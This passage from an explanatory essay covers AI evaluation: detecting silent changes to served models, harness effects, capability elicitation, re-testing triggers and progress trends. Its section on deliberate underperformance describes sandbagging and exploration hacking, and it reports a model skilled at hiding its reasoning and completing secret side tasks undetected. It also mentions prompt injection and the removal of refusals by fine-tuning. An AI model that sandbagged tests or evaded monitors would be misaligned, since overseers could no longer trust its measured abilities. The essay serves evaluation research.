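3. Calculate the distance W₁ + W₂ − 2B. If replies match in 12 places on average within each service but in only 10 between them, the distance is 12 + 12 − 20 = 4. If the services are the same, it should be close to zero.
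4. Shuffle the replies between the two services many times and recalculate the distance. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a distance at least as large as the real one.

With 25 prompts and a 5% false alarm rate, the test detected quantization and watermarking (a hidden statistical pattern that identifies machine-written text) with a median power of 77.4%. It was much weaker at telling 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones. After a single pass of fine-tuning on 1,000 examples, it detected the change more than half the time, even when the examples were code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. It easily detected the replacement of a model with one from another family.

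In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints, each one company's version of a particular Llama model. Eleven differed from the weights Meta had published. Each audit cost less than $1. One Llama endpoint from Perplexity was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was, but its replies were also less varied than they should have been, so a sampling setting might explain some of the difference.

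A large distance doesn't mean a worse model. On programming problems, the distance between two endpoints explained only 39% of the variation in the difference in their accuracy. The test can also miss real changes. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) reports that the test's power to detect quantization of smaller models stayed below 20% and was usually near 5%, no better than its false alarm rate. The paper also found large distances between copies of the same model hosted by different companies, apparently because the companies run it with different software.

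Detection is harder still if only some requests go to a different model. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) gives a formula for the number of requests a tester needs:

requests = ln(1/δ) / (ε × q)

The number of requests a tester needs to detect a substituted model depends on the share of requests that go to the substitute, the chance that a substitute's reply gives it away, and the acceptable chance of missing the substitution. When a small model was compressed from 16 bits to 4, each of its replies had a 42% chance of giving it away on prompts that allowed very varied replies. If a tenth of the traffic goes to the compressed version, a tester needs about 72 such requests for a 95% chance of at least one telltale reply. This is a minimum, because about 5% of genuine replies also look suspicious. On prompts with predictable replies, the chance was only 6%, so the compression was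 hardly detectable.

### Cheaper and more sensitive tests

Some services report the log probabilities of the most likely tokens, which carry more information than the sampled token. Chauvin and colleagues send the single letter "x", request one token, and compare the average log probabilities from two periods. In trials on open models, this method detected changes as small as one step of fine-tuning. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly checks would cost $0.14 a year, compared with $146 for model equality testing. Fine-tuning through a small adapter was harder to detect because it changes the weights much less.

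Researchers monitored 189 endpoints for over four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with published weights. When they asked some of the providers about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks AI didn't reply. Lambda and Nebius AI said they couldn't share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect changes without log probabilities, which were returned by only 23% of the endpoints the team could reach on OpenRouter, a marketplace for models. The method uses prompts where two tokens are almost tied as the most likely to come next. At temperature 0, an unchanged service will sometimes return one and sometimes the other, because of tiny variations in the arithmetic. After even a small change to the weights, it usually returns the same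 token every time. Three requests to one prompt aren't enough to show a change, since an unchanged service with an evenly tied pair gives three identical answers a quarter of the time. With three requests to each of five such prompts, the chance that every prompt gets three identical answers from an unchanged service is about 1 in 1,000.

Chauvin and colleagues checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days, sending each of five prompts three times, and found lasting changes in eight endpoints. Together AI's public changelog confirmed that the company had caused one of these changes by redirecting requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to an entirely different model with 14 billion parameters.

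### What Anthropic found when users complained

Anthropic has published two accounts of quality problems with its own models. The first, *A postmortem of three recent issues*, covers August and September 2025, when three faults overlapped in the software and hardware that run the models, although the weights had not changed.

- From 5 August, some short requests to Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for very long conversations. This affected 0.8% of requests at first. On 29 August, a routine change to how the company spread traffic between servers made it much worse, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour.
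- On 25 August, a faulty configuration made some servers give high probabilities to tokens that should have been very unlikely. A few users who wrote in English saw Thai or Chinese characters in the reply.
- A code change deployed at about the same time exposed a compiler bug in a shortcut for finding the most likely tokens. The shortcut sometimes dropped the best token, but only under certain server loads and model configurations. An earlier workaround had hidden the bug, and it could come and go depending on whether engineers had debugging tools switched on.

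Users noticed the faults in Claude before Anthropic did. They began complaining in early August, but Anthropic couldn't distinguish these complaints from the usual ones until they persisted. Its evaluations missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so it can still complete a task after producing a bad token. The evaluations were also noisy, and privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. The faults affected different models and hardware at different rates, so users' reports contradicted each other. Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), marks the case as resolved on 17 September, six weeks after the first fault appeared.

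An outside tester would also have struggled to detect the problem. If the misrouted replies had been as recognisable as the compressed model's (q = 0.42), a tester would have needed about 900 requests to catch one in early August, and 45 in the worst hour. In practice the routing was "sticky", so a conversation that reached the wrong server tended to stay there. One customer could therefore get many bad replies in a week while another, running careful tests, saw none.

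In spring 2026 the problems were mostly in the harness. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a second wave of complaints to three changes in its products:

| Change | Dates | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Faster replies, but users found Claude less intelligent |
| Old reasoning deleted after an idle hour | 26 March to 10 April | A bug repeated the deletion at every later turn, so Claude became forgetful |
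| Instruction to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final replies to 100 | 16 to 20 April | Worse coding |

The deletion bug handicapped Claude much as ARC Prize's standard harness did. Anthropic did not catch it in code reviews, automated tests or staff use because it appeared only in sessions that had been idle for an hour, and an unrelated display change suppressed it in most of the sessions where staff might have seen it. The length instruction had passed several weeks of testing. Anthropic found its effect only later, when it removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop.

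The API was unaffected throughout, so a tester who sent prompts directly to the model would have found no change. A daily tracker running inside Claude Code would have been exposed to the length instruction, but at 50 tasks a day it would have needed weeks to detect a 3-point drop, and the instruction lasted four days. The tracker also would not have triggered the deletion bug unless its tasks sat idle for an hour. Records of real work can cover such cases. The blogger ice-ice-bear (2026) mentions one outside analysis by Stella Laurenzo of 6,852 session files containing 234,000 tool calls.

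### Thirty-five releases of one harness

Users tend to blame the model when an agent gets worse, though the agent's harness may change several times a week. In *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the same Qwen model on their own server with 35 successive releases of Qwen Code, an open-source coding harness. Each release attempted the same 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks twice.

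The share of tasks solved ranged from 23% to 39%, with no significant trend, and one of the earliest releases had one of the best scores. Average token use per task rose by more than 70%, from about 391,000 in the first nine releases to 668,000 in the latest ones. Newer releases had longer instructions and took more turns.

The releases' average scores spread over 16 points, which suggests that some releases really did differ, but a change of less than about 7 points from one release to the next could easily be chance. Ben Sghaier and colleagues argue that the ups and downs must reflect real changes in the harness, because the two runs of each release agreed on 87.7% of tasks. That agreement isn't high enough to support their claim. With 12.3% disagreement, each release's average has a standard error of about 2.5 points from rerun variation alone, so 35 equally good releases would still spread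 over roughly 10 points. The absence of a trend also doesn't rule out a slow improvement of a few points.

The rise in token use is much clearer and could be a useful signal for outsiders. Between versions 0.1.4 and 0.1.5, released a day apart, the pass rate stayed at 26% while token use rose by 52%. The release included rewritten search tools and changes to how the harness presents their output to the model, all of which had passed the project's automated checks. A user who tracked only the pass rate would have missed the change, but would have noticed a higher bill.

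### What outsiders can't establish without the weights

An outsider can sometimes narrow down the cause of a change. If a product gets worse while the same model behaves as before through the API, the harness is probably the cause. If the API's outputs have changed too, the tests described here can't distinguish fine-tuning from quantization, a hidden system prompt or new hardware. Chauvin and colleagues don't try to, because they argue that any lasting change in outputs matters to users and that companies should disclose it.

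The tests also need a reference to compare with. For open models, the tester can run the published weights, which allows more demanding checks. *DiFR* (2025) describes one that takes one reply from the service and about 100 from a local copy, then checks whether the service's tokens rank where they should among the local model's predictions. For closed models, the only reference is the service's own earlier outputs, so a tester who saved none before a suspected change has nothing to compare with.

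A finding of no change also applies only to the prompts and route the tester used, and a provider could in principle recognise monitoring requests and answer them with the old model. Cryptographic proofs that a reply came from particular weights would solve this problem, but one method takes several minutes per proof for a 13-billion-parameter model, and any such scheme needs the provider's cooperation.

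Outputs are also weak evidence of whether a model has lost an ability. When a service stops performing a task, a customer can try other prompts, but usually can't switch off the filters or fine-tune the model briefly to see whether the ability comes back.

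## Can tests of one version show what a modified version could do?

Before releasing a model, its developer can switch off the filters and fine-tune the weights to see what the model can do, which most customers can't. The developer has a strong reason to do this for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into computer systems. A reassuring result from testing one configuration might stop being true within weeks, because a user may write a better harness, someone who steals the weights may train away the model's refusals, or the developer may ship an update.

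The best version to test depends on who might do the modifying:

| Who modifies the system | What they can change | Version to test |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user | Prompts, tools and harness | The released product with its filters on, in the best harness testers can build |
| Approved user of a less filtered version | The same, with fewer filters in the way | The less filtered version |
| Thief, or anyone if the weights are public | Everything, including the weights | A version without refusals or filters, fine-tuned for the dangerous task |
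| The developer | Everything, with far more computing power | Each new version, once it has changed enough |

Safety filters are separate software, so a thief who copies only the weights doesn't get them. Refusals learned in training are part of the weights, but a little fine-tuning usually removes them. Developers therefore also test "helpful-only" versions of their models, which lack these safeguards. When Anthropic tested the helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 in a simulated influence campaign, the model scored within the range that the company associates with its threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive because the test seemed too easy for current models and its targets were simulated people.

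### Strong elicitation and a safety margin

Developers usually make the model perform as well as possible in the test, leave some room for error, and test again later. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* divides such a test into four steps. The developer chooses a measure of harm, such as the number of security holes that a model plants in the company's code each month. It then builds a proxy task that resembles the harmful one, elicits the best performance it can on that task, and uses the result to estimate a limit on the real harm. The elicited score is supposed to be an upper bound, meaning that nobody should be able to get better performance from the model in actual use.

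An invented example shows how the margin works. Suppose a developer has decided that a model needs stronger protections once it can solve 50% of a set of proxy tasks. Its testers reach 38%, with a standard error of 4 points. The upper end of a one-sided 95% interval is 38 + 1.645 × 4, or about 44.6%, which leaves 5.4 points for later improvements. If better harnesses and training methods add 2 points a month, they will use up that margin in 2.7 months. If new protections take a month to put in place, the next test has to come within 1.7 months. In general, the developer needs

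E + 1.645s + g(t + r) < T

where E is the elicited score, s its standard error, g the expected gain per month, t the time until the next test, r the time needed to respond and T the threshold.

Of these, g is the hardest to estimate because gains are uneven. Swapping one working harness for another usually changes a coding score by less than 5 points, so the margin in the example would cover most such swaps. But two memory settings raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games by 25 points in one step. An estimate of g based on months of small gains would have been too low to cover that increase.

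Testers can also underestimate E by assuming that the most expensive setting gives the best result. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on FrontierCode, a coding benchmark, at its "xhigh" reasoning setting and 45.7% at "max" (Aleinikov, 2026, *Claude Fable 5.2*). The max setting cost $44.70 per task, about three times as much as xhigh. The 3.4-point difference might be chance, but it is a good reason to test several settings.

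### When the bound holds

Redwood Research argues that the bound holds only if the testers are at least as capable as the people they stand in for. A team of 100 full-time contractors, for example, probably has more people and more skill than all the lone terrorists who might misuse a model. If the contractors can't get dangerous help from it, the terrorists probably can't either. But the team may be much less capable than a government's weapons programme, so the same result would give less reassurance about theft by a state.

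If someone publishes a better way to fine-tune models, both lone attackers and the contractors can use it, so the developer can keep its estimate up to date by repeating the test with the new method. Redwood Research treats a changing deployment as a series of short periods in which little changes, with a new test for each period.

This works only while the weights are secure. A developer that still controls the model can add filters or withdraw it if a later test goes badly. Once the weights are public or stolen, the developer can't remove a danger that a later test reveals, so the original margin has to cover everything anyone will ever learn to do with them. Redwood Research doubts that a developer could find testers who match the whole machine-learning research community, so for public weights the developer has to rely on a forecast of future methods. One evaluation is a poor basis for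 such a forecast. METR, for instance, tried to improve GPT-4 without direct access to the weights and left out some obvious techniques.

A test can also miss what a model could do as part of a larger system. According to paddo, the security firm Trajectory Labs sent Fable 5.1 about 6,500 requests over 74 hours in search of a working exploit, a program that takes advantage of a security flaw. The firm got none with Fable 5.1 alone, but it got four when it added a second, weaker model, without any change to either model's weights.

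The biology tests of Claude Mythos 5.2 show how hard it is to know whether elicitation was strong enough. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's account of an exercise in which 32 participants had 16 hours to work with the model on a scenario about either bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) or rare earths. Of these, 27 thought they could not have finished in that time without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with Claude Opus 5.5. But no report has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

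The teams also reported significant operational problems, which Anthropic attributed to particular products and tools, not necessarily to the model. A better harness might have produced better reports from the same weights. It probably wouldn't have fixed everything, because Anthropic also found that the model overestimated how original its ideas were and cited papers with little relevance. Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 falls short of the company's higher biology threshold, which concerns novel weapons, but he isn't convinced that this method would detect a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

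### Models that underperform on purpose

So far, we have assumed that the model does its best once testers find the right prompts and tools. A model is sandbagging if it deliberately does badly on a test, perhaps to appear safe. If a model can tell a test from real use, it may do far worse on the test than it would after release. A larger team of testers doesn't solve this problem, because the gap is caused by the model rather than by the testers' lack of effort or skill.

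Fine-tuning may stop a model from holding back. A model that holds back during training gets a lower reward or a higher loss, and a general tendency not to hold back should be easy to learn. Redwood Research compares this to training a model not to refuse requests, which takes very few examples. However, the argument depends on two conditions.

Training can correct sandbagging only if the model holds back on the training tasks as well as on the test. Suppose a developer trains a model on five dangerous tasks and tests it on five others. If the model sandbags only on collusion with other AI systems, and that task is in the test set, training will never correct the behaviour. The developer would see a low score and could wrongly conclude that the model can't collude.

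The training signal also has to reward the model's best work. If the model is better at a task than the people who write the demonstrations, imitating them could make it worse. On RE-Bench, a benchmark of AI research tasks, AI agents checked their score about eight times as often as human experts did, so human working habits may not suit them. Reinforcement learning needs no demonstrations, but it can only reinforce what the model tries. A model could avoid every strategy that would reveal the ability, a behaviour researchers call exploration hacking. Training would then have no successful attempts to reinforce, as with maths problems on which every attempt fails.

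In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to hide abilities by imitating a weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. Fine-tuning on a few high-quality demonstrations, without the password, was often enough to restore the hidden ability in full. It could even restore abilities locked with a different password. Reinforcement learning often worked too, but elicitation was less reliable without good demonstrations.

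*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest in which one team trained models to underperform and another team tried to identify them. Training on a single correct demonstration restored the sandbagging models' full performance. It sometimes improved the honest models too, so an improvement after fine-tuning doesn't prove that a model had been holding back. The training may have taught it something new. This distinction matters less for a safety test, because if someone who stole the model could get the same result with the same training, the developer has to plan for that in either case.

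These experiments are encouraging, but Redwood Research points out that all such models underperform because someone designed them to. A model that learned to sandbag by itself might do so in a way that is harder to remove with fine-tuning. The experiments can also check only for abilities that researchers have already seen. If no known method brings out an ability, researchers have no earlier score to compare with the restored one.

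Sandbagging might also leave traces in the results. A model that fails easy questions while answering hard ones looks suspicious, as does one that scores well below the trend set by earlier models. Redwood Research suggests that low scores would stand out if a model held back on only a few tasks, and that ordinary training would be likely to remove the habit if it held back on many. Sandbagging is harder to spot for unusual abilities, such as fooling a tool that reads a model's internal activity, because nobody knows what score to expect.

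Anthropic's monitoring found no sandbagging by Mythos 5.1. But the model was also among the best Anthropic had tested at controlling the content of its private reasoning and at completing secret side tasks undetected. Anthropic took this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor, which makes the lack of observed sandbagging somewhat less reassuring.

### One model, two levels of access

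The current Fable and Mythos models show the difference between what a model can do and what a particular user can get it to do. Like the June pair, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 share one underlying model, and Anthropic offers the less filtered Mythos only to approved organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research. Someone who stole Fable's weights could therefore use every ability that tests of Mythos reveal, while an ordinary customer would first have to get past the filters.

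Anthropic's published scores give a clearer comparison for the previous pair, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. On the 66 tasks of Terminal-Bench 4.0, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%, according to paddo. The 5.1-point gap equals between three and four tasks. In a note under the table, Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks on which "earlier, less precise cyber safeguards intervened" and passed the work to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic has since made the safeguards more precise, so the gap may overstate what Fable 5.1's customers lost.

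Paddo calls the gap real because each score has a standard error of about 2 points. That isn't quite enough, because if the errors are independent, the difference has a standard error of 2.8 points and a 95% interval from about −0.4 to +10.6, which includes zero. A paired comparison might narrow the interval. Anthropic has better evidence, since it knows the weights are identical and can see which tasks triggered the filters.

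The size of such a gap also depends on how the tester scores tasks where safeguards intervene. On OSWorld, a test of computer use, and AutomationBench, a test of professional tasks, Fable 5.1 received zero for every such task. Passing those tasks to Opus 4.8, an older model, would have earned points whenever it succeeded.

Filters that most users rarely notice can have a large effect on a benchmark. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June, it said that the model's safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. But according to a chart in *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, Fable 5 fell back to another model 100% of the time on ProgramBench, which tests rebuilding whole programs. Independent testers could not readily tell which model they were getting. An outside ProgramBench score for Fable 5 would therefore be weak evidence of what its weights can do.

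A test of Mythos gives a reasonable upper bound on the dangerous abilities available to Fable's users, but not on how badly Fable can behave. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. With the stronger of two attackers, the filters sent 64% of requests to a fallback model, and every successful attack came from a fallback model's response. None of the 2,826 responses from Fable 5.1 itself led to a successful attack, but the filters had probably diverted the most suspicious requests.

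The whole product also scored as slightly less aligned than Mythos 5.1 alone, because the fallback models answered some requests that Mythos would have refused. A test of the unfiltered model couldn't have shown this effect of adding a safeguard.

### Deciding when to test again

Full safety tests can take experts weeks, so developers don't repeat them after every change. Instead, they often compare a new model with one they have already assessed. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes two ways to show that the new model's risk is acceptable. Developers can show that it is less capable than a model that was safe enough without safeguards, or that it is about as capable as a model that was safe with certain safeguards and will have similar ones. The second argument fails if someone steals the new model's weights.

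Anthropic has used such comparisons. It noted that Claude Opus 5 was not more capable overall than Fable 5, which it had already assessed. It also judged that Claude Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 in biology and chemistry and shared several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below the threshold for novel weapons.

Small differences can add up, however. Suppose a company skips the full tests whenever a model scores less than 5 points above the previous one. If each release gains 3 points, the sixth will be 18 points above the last fully tested model, and no release will have triggered the full tests. Comparing each release with the last fully tested model would trigger them at the second release.

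The Frontier Model Forum also suggests that some commercially useful changes, such as a longer context or basic computer use, might not need additional tests. That could be right for some risks, but context length can greatly affect performance on long tasks. In Lewis's experiment, one model solved more than twice as many software tasks with the largest context window as with the smallest when it was given its full history.

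Companies have also set triggers for new tests, and they revise them often. Anthropic's policy of October 2024 called for a comprehensive assessment if a model's results in risk-relevant tests corresponded to a fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure that counts more efficient training methods as extra computing power. The policy also called for an assessment once six months' worth of fine-tuning and other elicitation improvements had accumulated. Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, aimed for tests at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress.

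OpenAI's April 2025 framework relied more on judgement. It covered significant changes in how the company deploys an existing model, such as letting customers fine-tune it, and updates that bring unexpectedly large gains in capability. Google DeepMind also moved towards judgement in September 2025, when it tied further assessments to meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance. By September 2026, Anthropic described its commitment as regular evaluation against its risk thresholds. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists changes to two of those thresholds, for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. Changing a threshold can alter whether a model needs stronger protections, even if the model stays the same.

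The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 address a different question, which is when a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model becomes legally responsible as a provider. Generally, the modification must take more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the modifier can't find out or estimate that figure, the cutoff is a third of a fixed threshold instead. That threshold is 10^25 operations for models that the EU's AI Act treats as posing systemic risk.

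This is how the rules would treat two common changes:

| Rule | New harness, same weights | Small fine-tune |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | At the six-month limit, or earlier if risk-relevant tests showed a large enough gain | The same |
| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | No clear trigger, unless the company counted it as fine-tuning progress | At the three-month limit |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | If the company judged the change in deployment significant | If the company noticed an unexpectedly large gain |
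| European Commission, July 2025 | Never, because it uses no training compute | Almost never |

DeepSeek's models show that the Commission's rule can leave out fine-tuning that greatly improves a model's test scores. DeepSeek put the cost of training DeepSeek-V3 at about $5.6 million. It spent $294,000, about 5% of that, on making its two reasoning models, and one of them, R1, scored twice as high as V3 on AIME 2024. Cost is only a rough guide to the number of operations, but 5% is far below the rule's threshold of a third. Another company that did the same work would not have become a provider under the rule. Removing a model's refusals takes much less training than DeepSeek used to make its reasoning models.

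The Commission's threshold is meant to divide legal duties between companies, not to detect danger, and a much lower one would burden thousands of small firms that adapt models for harmless purposes. The original developer keeps its own duties. A separate EU code of practice, also from July 2025, suggests that developers of the riskiest models set trigger points for lighter tests, which can depend on time, who has access, the computing power a model uses when it runs, or the tools available to it. Such triggers could cover a new harness, but only if it is the original developer's own or the developer hears about it.

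Calendar-based triggers cover gradual improvements of every kind, but they rely on a steady pace of progress. Mowshowitz cites an estimate by METR that AI research inside Anthropic was moving about 1.9 times as fast as before. At that rate, six months would bring as much progress as about 11 months used to.

A trigger based on capability avoids both problems, but the developer has to run some test to know when it has been met. The developer could run a short automated test after every change to the weights or the harness, and run the full tests only if the score rises enough. With one attempt per task and as much disagreement as in the earlier example of configurations A and B, reliably detecting a 3-point gain would take about 1,900 tasks. A 25-point gain, like Sol's, would take fewer than 30. A small test would therefore catch a sudden jump, but the developer would detect slow improvement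 only by continuing to compare new versions with the last one that had the full tests.

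## What does this do to progress trends and forecasts?

A progress trend is a line through the scores of successive models, and it misleads if the harness changed along the way. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, many news reports compared its 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol had scored in July. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, the outlet's own launch coverage made this comparison without mentioning that the two scores came from different harnesses. These are the published scores on the semi-private games:

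| | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | none published |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |

In the standard harness, which deletes the model's private reasoning after every move, Astra beat Sol by 54.9 points. This is the only like-for-like comparison in the table. The other 37.2 points of the 92.1-point difference appeared when ARC Prize moved Astra to the adapter. (About one of those points came from a change in reasoning effort.)

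Crediting 55 points to the new model and 37 to the harness assumes that the model changes first and the harness second. Calculating the split in the other order requires Sol's score in the adapter, which nobody has published. A rough estimate can be made from OpenAI's experiment on the public games, where similar memory settings raised Sol from 13.3% to 38.3%. If the adapter multiplied Sol's semi-private score by the same factor, Sol would reach about 22%, and if it added the same number of points, about 33%. Changing the harness first would then credit 15 to 25 points to the harness and 67 to 77 to the model.

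The two calculations differ because the adapter probably helped Astra more than it would have helped Sol. Running Sol in the adapter would show how large this interaction is, but not how to divide it between the model and the harness.

The choice of harness also affects the trend measured afterwards. In the standard harness, OpenAI's best score rose to 70.3% with GPT-6.2 Astra in December. With the adapter, it rose from 99.9% to 100%, so that series cannot show further improvement.

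An older model's score can change too. TNW reports that Fortune compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch post and found that the company had changed five figures after publication. Sol's score on the ExploitBench benchmark rose from 5.5% to 11.5% because the later figure came from a reasoning setting that OpenAI doesn't sell. Doubling the old model's score halves the ratio of the new score to the old one, even though the new model hasn't changed.

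### Converting a gain into training compute

Ten points may be much harder to gain on one benchmark than on another, so forecasters have looked for a common unit. In 2023, Tom Davidson, Jean-Stanislas Denain, Pablo Villalobos and Guillem Bas proposed the compute-equivalent gain in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. It is the factor by which training compute would have to grow to give the same benefit as an improvement made after training.

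Let P(C) be the score that models reach with training compute C and no improvement. If a model trained with compute C₀ scores P₁ after the improvement, then

compute-equivalent gain = C₁ / C₀, where P(C₁) = P₁

If every tenfold increase in training compute adds b points, an improvement of Δ points has a compute-equivalent gain of 10^(Δ/b). Suppose b is 8 and a new harness adds 5 points. The gain is 10^(5/8), or about 4.2, so the developer would have needed about 4.2 times as much training compute to get the same score with the old harness.

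Davidson and colleagues applied compute-equivalent gain to published results on prompting, tools, harnesses, fine-tuning and methods for choosing the best of several answers. Most of these techniques improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and some more than a twentyfold increase. Epoch AI later estimated that reasoning methods cut the necessary pretraining compute to about a tenth, which is a compute-equivalent gain of about 10.

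The unit is convenient because many forecasts start from the growth of computing power. If training compute grows fourfold a year, a gain of 4.2 is like getting about a year's growth all at once. But the exponent magnifies small errors. If the 5-point improvement has a standard error of 2 points, the gain ranges from 2.4 to 7.5 within one standard error either way. And if b were 5 instead of 8, the same improvement would be a gain of 10.

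A more serious weakness is that no single compute-equivalent gain can describe an improvement that helps with only some tasks. Suppose a memory feature adds 20 points on a benchmark of long tasks and nothing on five benchmarks of short ones. If b is 8 throughout, the compute-equivalent gain is 316 on the long tasks and 1 on each of the others. Averaging the scores first gives an improvement of 3.3 points and a gain of 2.6. But a model trained with 316 times as much compute would do better on all six benchmarks, and one trained with 2.6 times as much would do slightly better on all six, whereas the memory feature improves results on only one.

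Some improvements can't sensibly be expressed as a change in training compute. A model with a web browser can report today's share prices, but no amount of training on old text would let it do so without one. R1-Zero scored 45 points above DeepSeek's chat model on one benchmark and 45 below it on another, so the extra reasoning training was equivalent to a large increase in compute on the first and a large decrease on the second.

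### Joining many benchmarks into one index

Most benchmarks are useful for only a few years, because early models score near zero and later ones near 100%. A capability index joins many of them into one longer series. Epoch AI's index uses a statistical model like those that exam designers use to compare students who took different papers:

expected score of model m on benchmark b = 1 / (1 + e^(−α_b (C_m − D_b)))

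Here C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. Epoch chooses the values that best fit all the known scores, then rescales C_m to get the index. Epoch can compare two models with no benchmark in common, as long as other models' scores link their benchmarks.

The formula has no term for the harness or the reasoning setting, so any effect they have shows up elsewhere in the fit. Suppose testers adopt a better harness for one benchmark and it helps all models equally. If they rerun every model, all the scores on that benchmark rise together, its estimated difficulty falls, and no model's index score changes. If they use the new harness only for new models, the old scores keep the estimated difficulty where it was, so the new models look more capable than they are.

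The size of the error depends on how many benchmarks it affects. If a better harness adds 10 index points on each of three out of ten equally weighted benchmarks, it raises a new model's index score by about 3 points. Epoch measured the best models improving by 16.6 points a year, so 3 points is about two months of progress.

Epoch AI's table of scores up to December 2025 mixes settings. It lists GPT-5.1 at "high" reasoning effort and GPT-5.2 at "xhigh", while several Claude models have thinking budgets between 32,000 and 64,000 tokens. GPT-5.2 leads GPT-5.1 by 1.8 points, but the table doesn't show how much of that lead came from the higher setting. The lead could also be due to chance, since the interval for GPT-5.2 alone runs from 149 to 157. Mixing settings is reasonable if the index is meant to show the best each model can do, and is a problem only for readers who treat the trend as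 a record of improvements in the weights.

An average can also hide large changes. TNW reports that Astra scored 61 on the Intelligence Index of the testing company Artificial Analysis, the same as the model it replaced. Astra made fewer false statements and did better at long knowledge work, but did worse on other tests, including banking support and scientific programming. The next day, Artificial Analysis replaced this version of the index with one that had harder tasks, so forecasters can't simply add new scores to the old series.

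The best score on Epoch's index rose almost twice as fast over the two years to late 2025 as over the previous two years, with the acceleration starting in April 2024. Growth in METR's time horizon also sped up by 40% in October 2024. Reasoning models, more reinforcement learning and more computation per answer all arrived at about that time, so these trends don't show which change mattered most.

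Epoch AI also looked for a change in the rate of progress on WeirdML V2, a programming benchmark that gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no external tools. A single straight line fitted the results best. If much of the speed-up elsewhere came from models learning to use longer reasoning and more tools, a benchmark with tight limits should show less of it. Epoch suggests that recent reinforcement learning may not have focused on such conditions. However, this is only one benchmark of this kind, so the difference could reflect its particular tasks.

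The line through the best scores can also hide differences between companies. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread begun in 2024 on the forum LessWrong, the blogger nostalgebraist argues that the 2024 acceleration appeared in OpenAI's models but not in Anthropic's. Anthropic's pace roughly doubled in late 2025. On this reading, each company sped up once, perhaps when it began large-scale reinforcement learning.

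EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR thought AI assistance with research had probably caused much of Anthropic's acceleration, but had no decisive evidence. If AI is speeding up the research that produces better AI, the pace may keep rising. If the acceleration came instead from adopting large-scale reinforcement learning, the pace should settle at its new level, because a company can adopt it only once.

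### Pretraining loss as a yardstick

Changes to a harness, a reasoning setting or post-training cannot affect how well the original pretrained model predicts text. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed using this predictive ability as a common measure of progress. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that most of the seemingly separate techniques AI developers use only harness an intelligence that comes from one simpler process, training a network to predict, or equivalently to compress, a very large body of data. Pachocki concludes that progress in prediction should be the key to understanding progress in AI.

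In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) uses the sentence "I really like chocolate" to explain how a model's loss is calculated. The tester gives the model the first three words, notes the probability it assigns to "chocolate", and takes the negative natural logarithm of that probability. The average over all the tokens in a text is the loss, and e raised to the loss is the perplexity. On OpenAI's test text, GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 corresponds to a typical probability of about 40% for the correct token, and GPT-4.5's loss of 0.876 to about 42%.

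Pachocki wanted the measure to inform shared safety standards as well as forecasts. As Kaplan describes the proposal, developers would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. Each developer would promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone.

OpenAI published the losses of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5. Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to them for METR, leaving out an unreleased internal model. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Other ways of fitting the trend give a factor between four and ten, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

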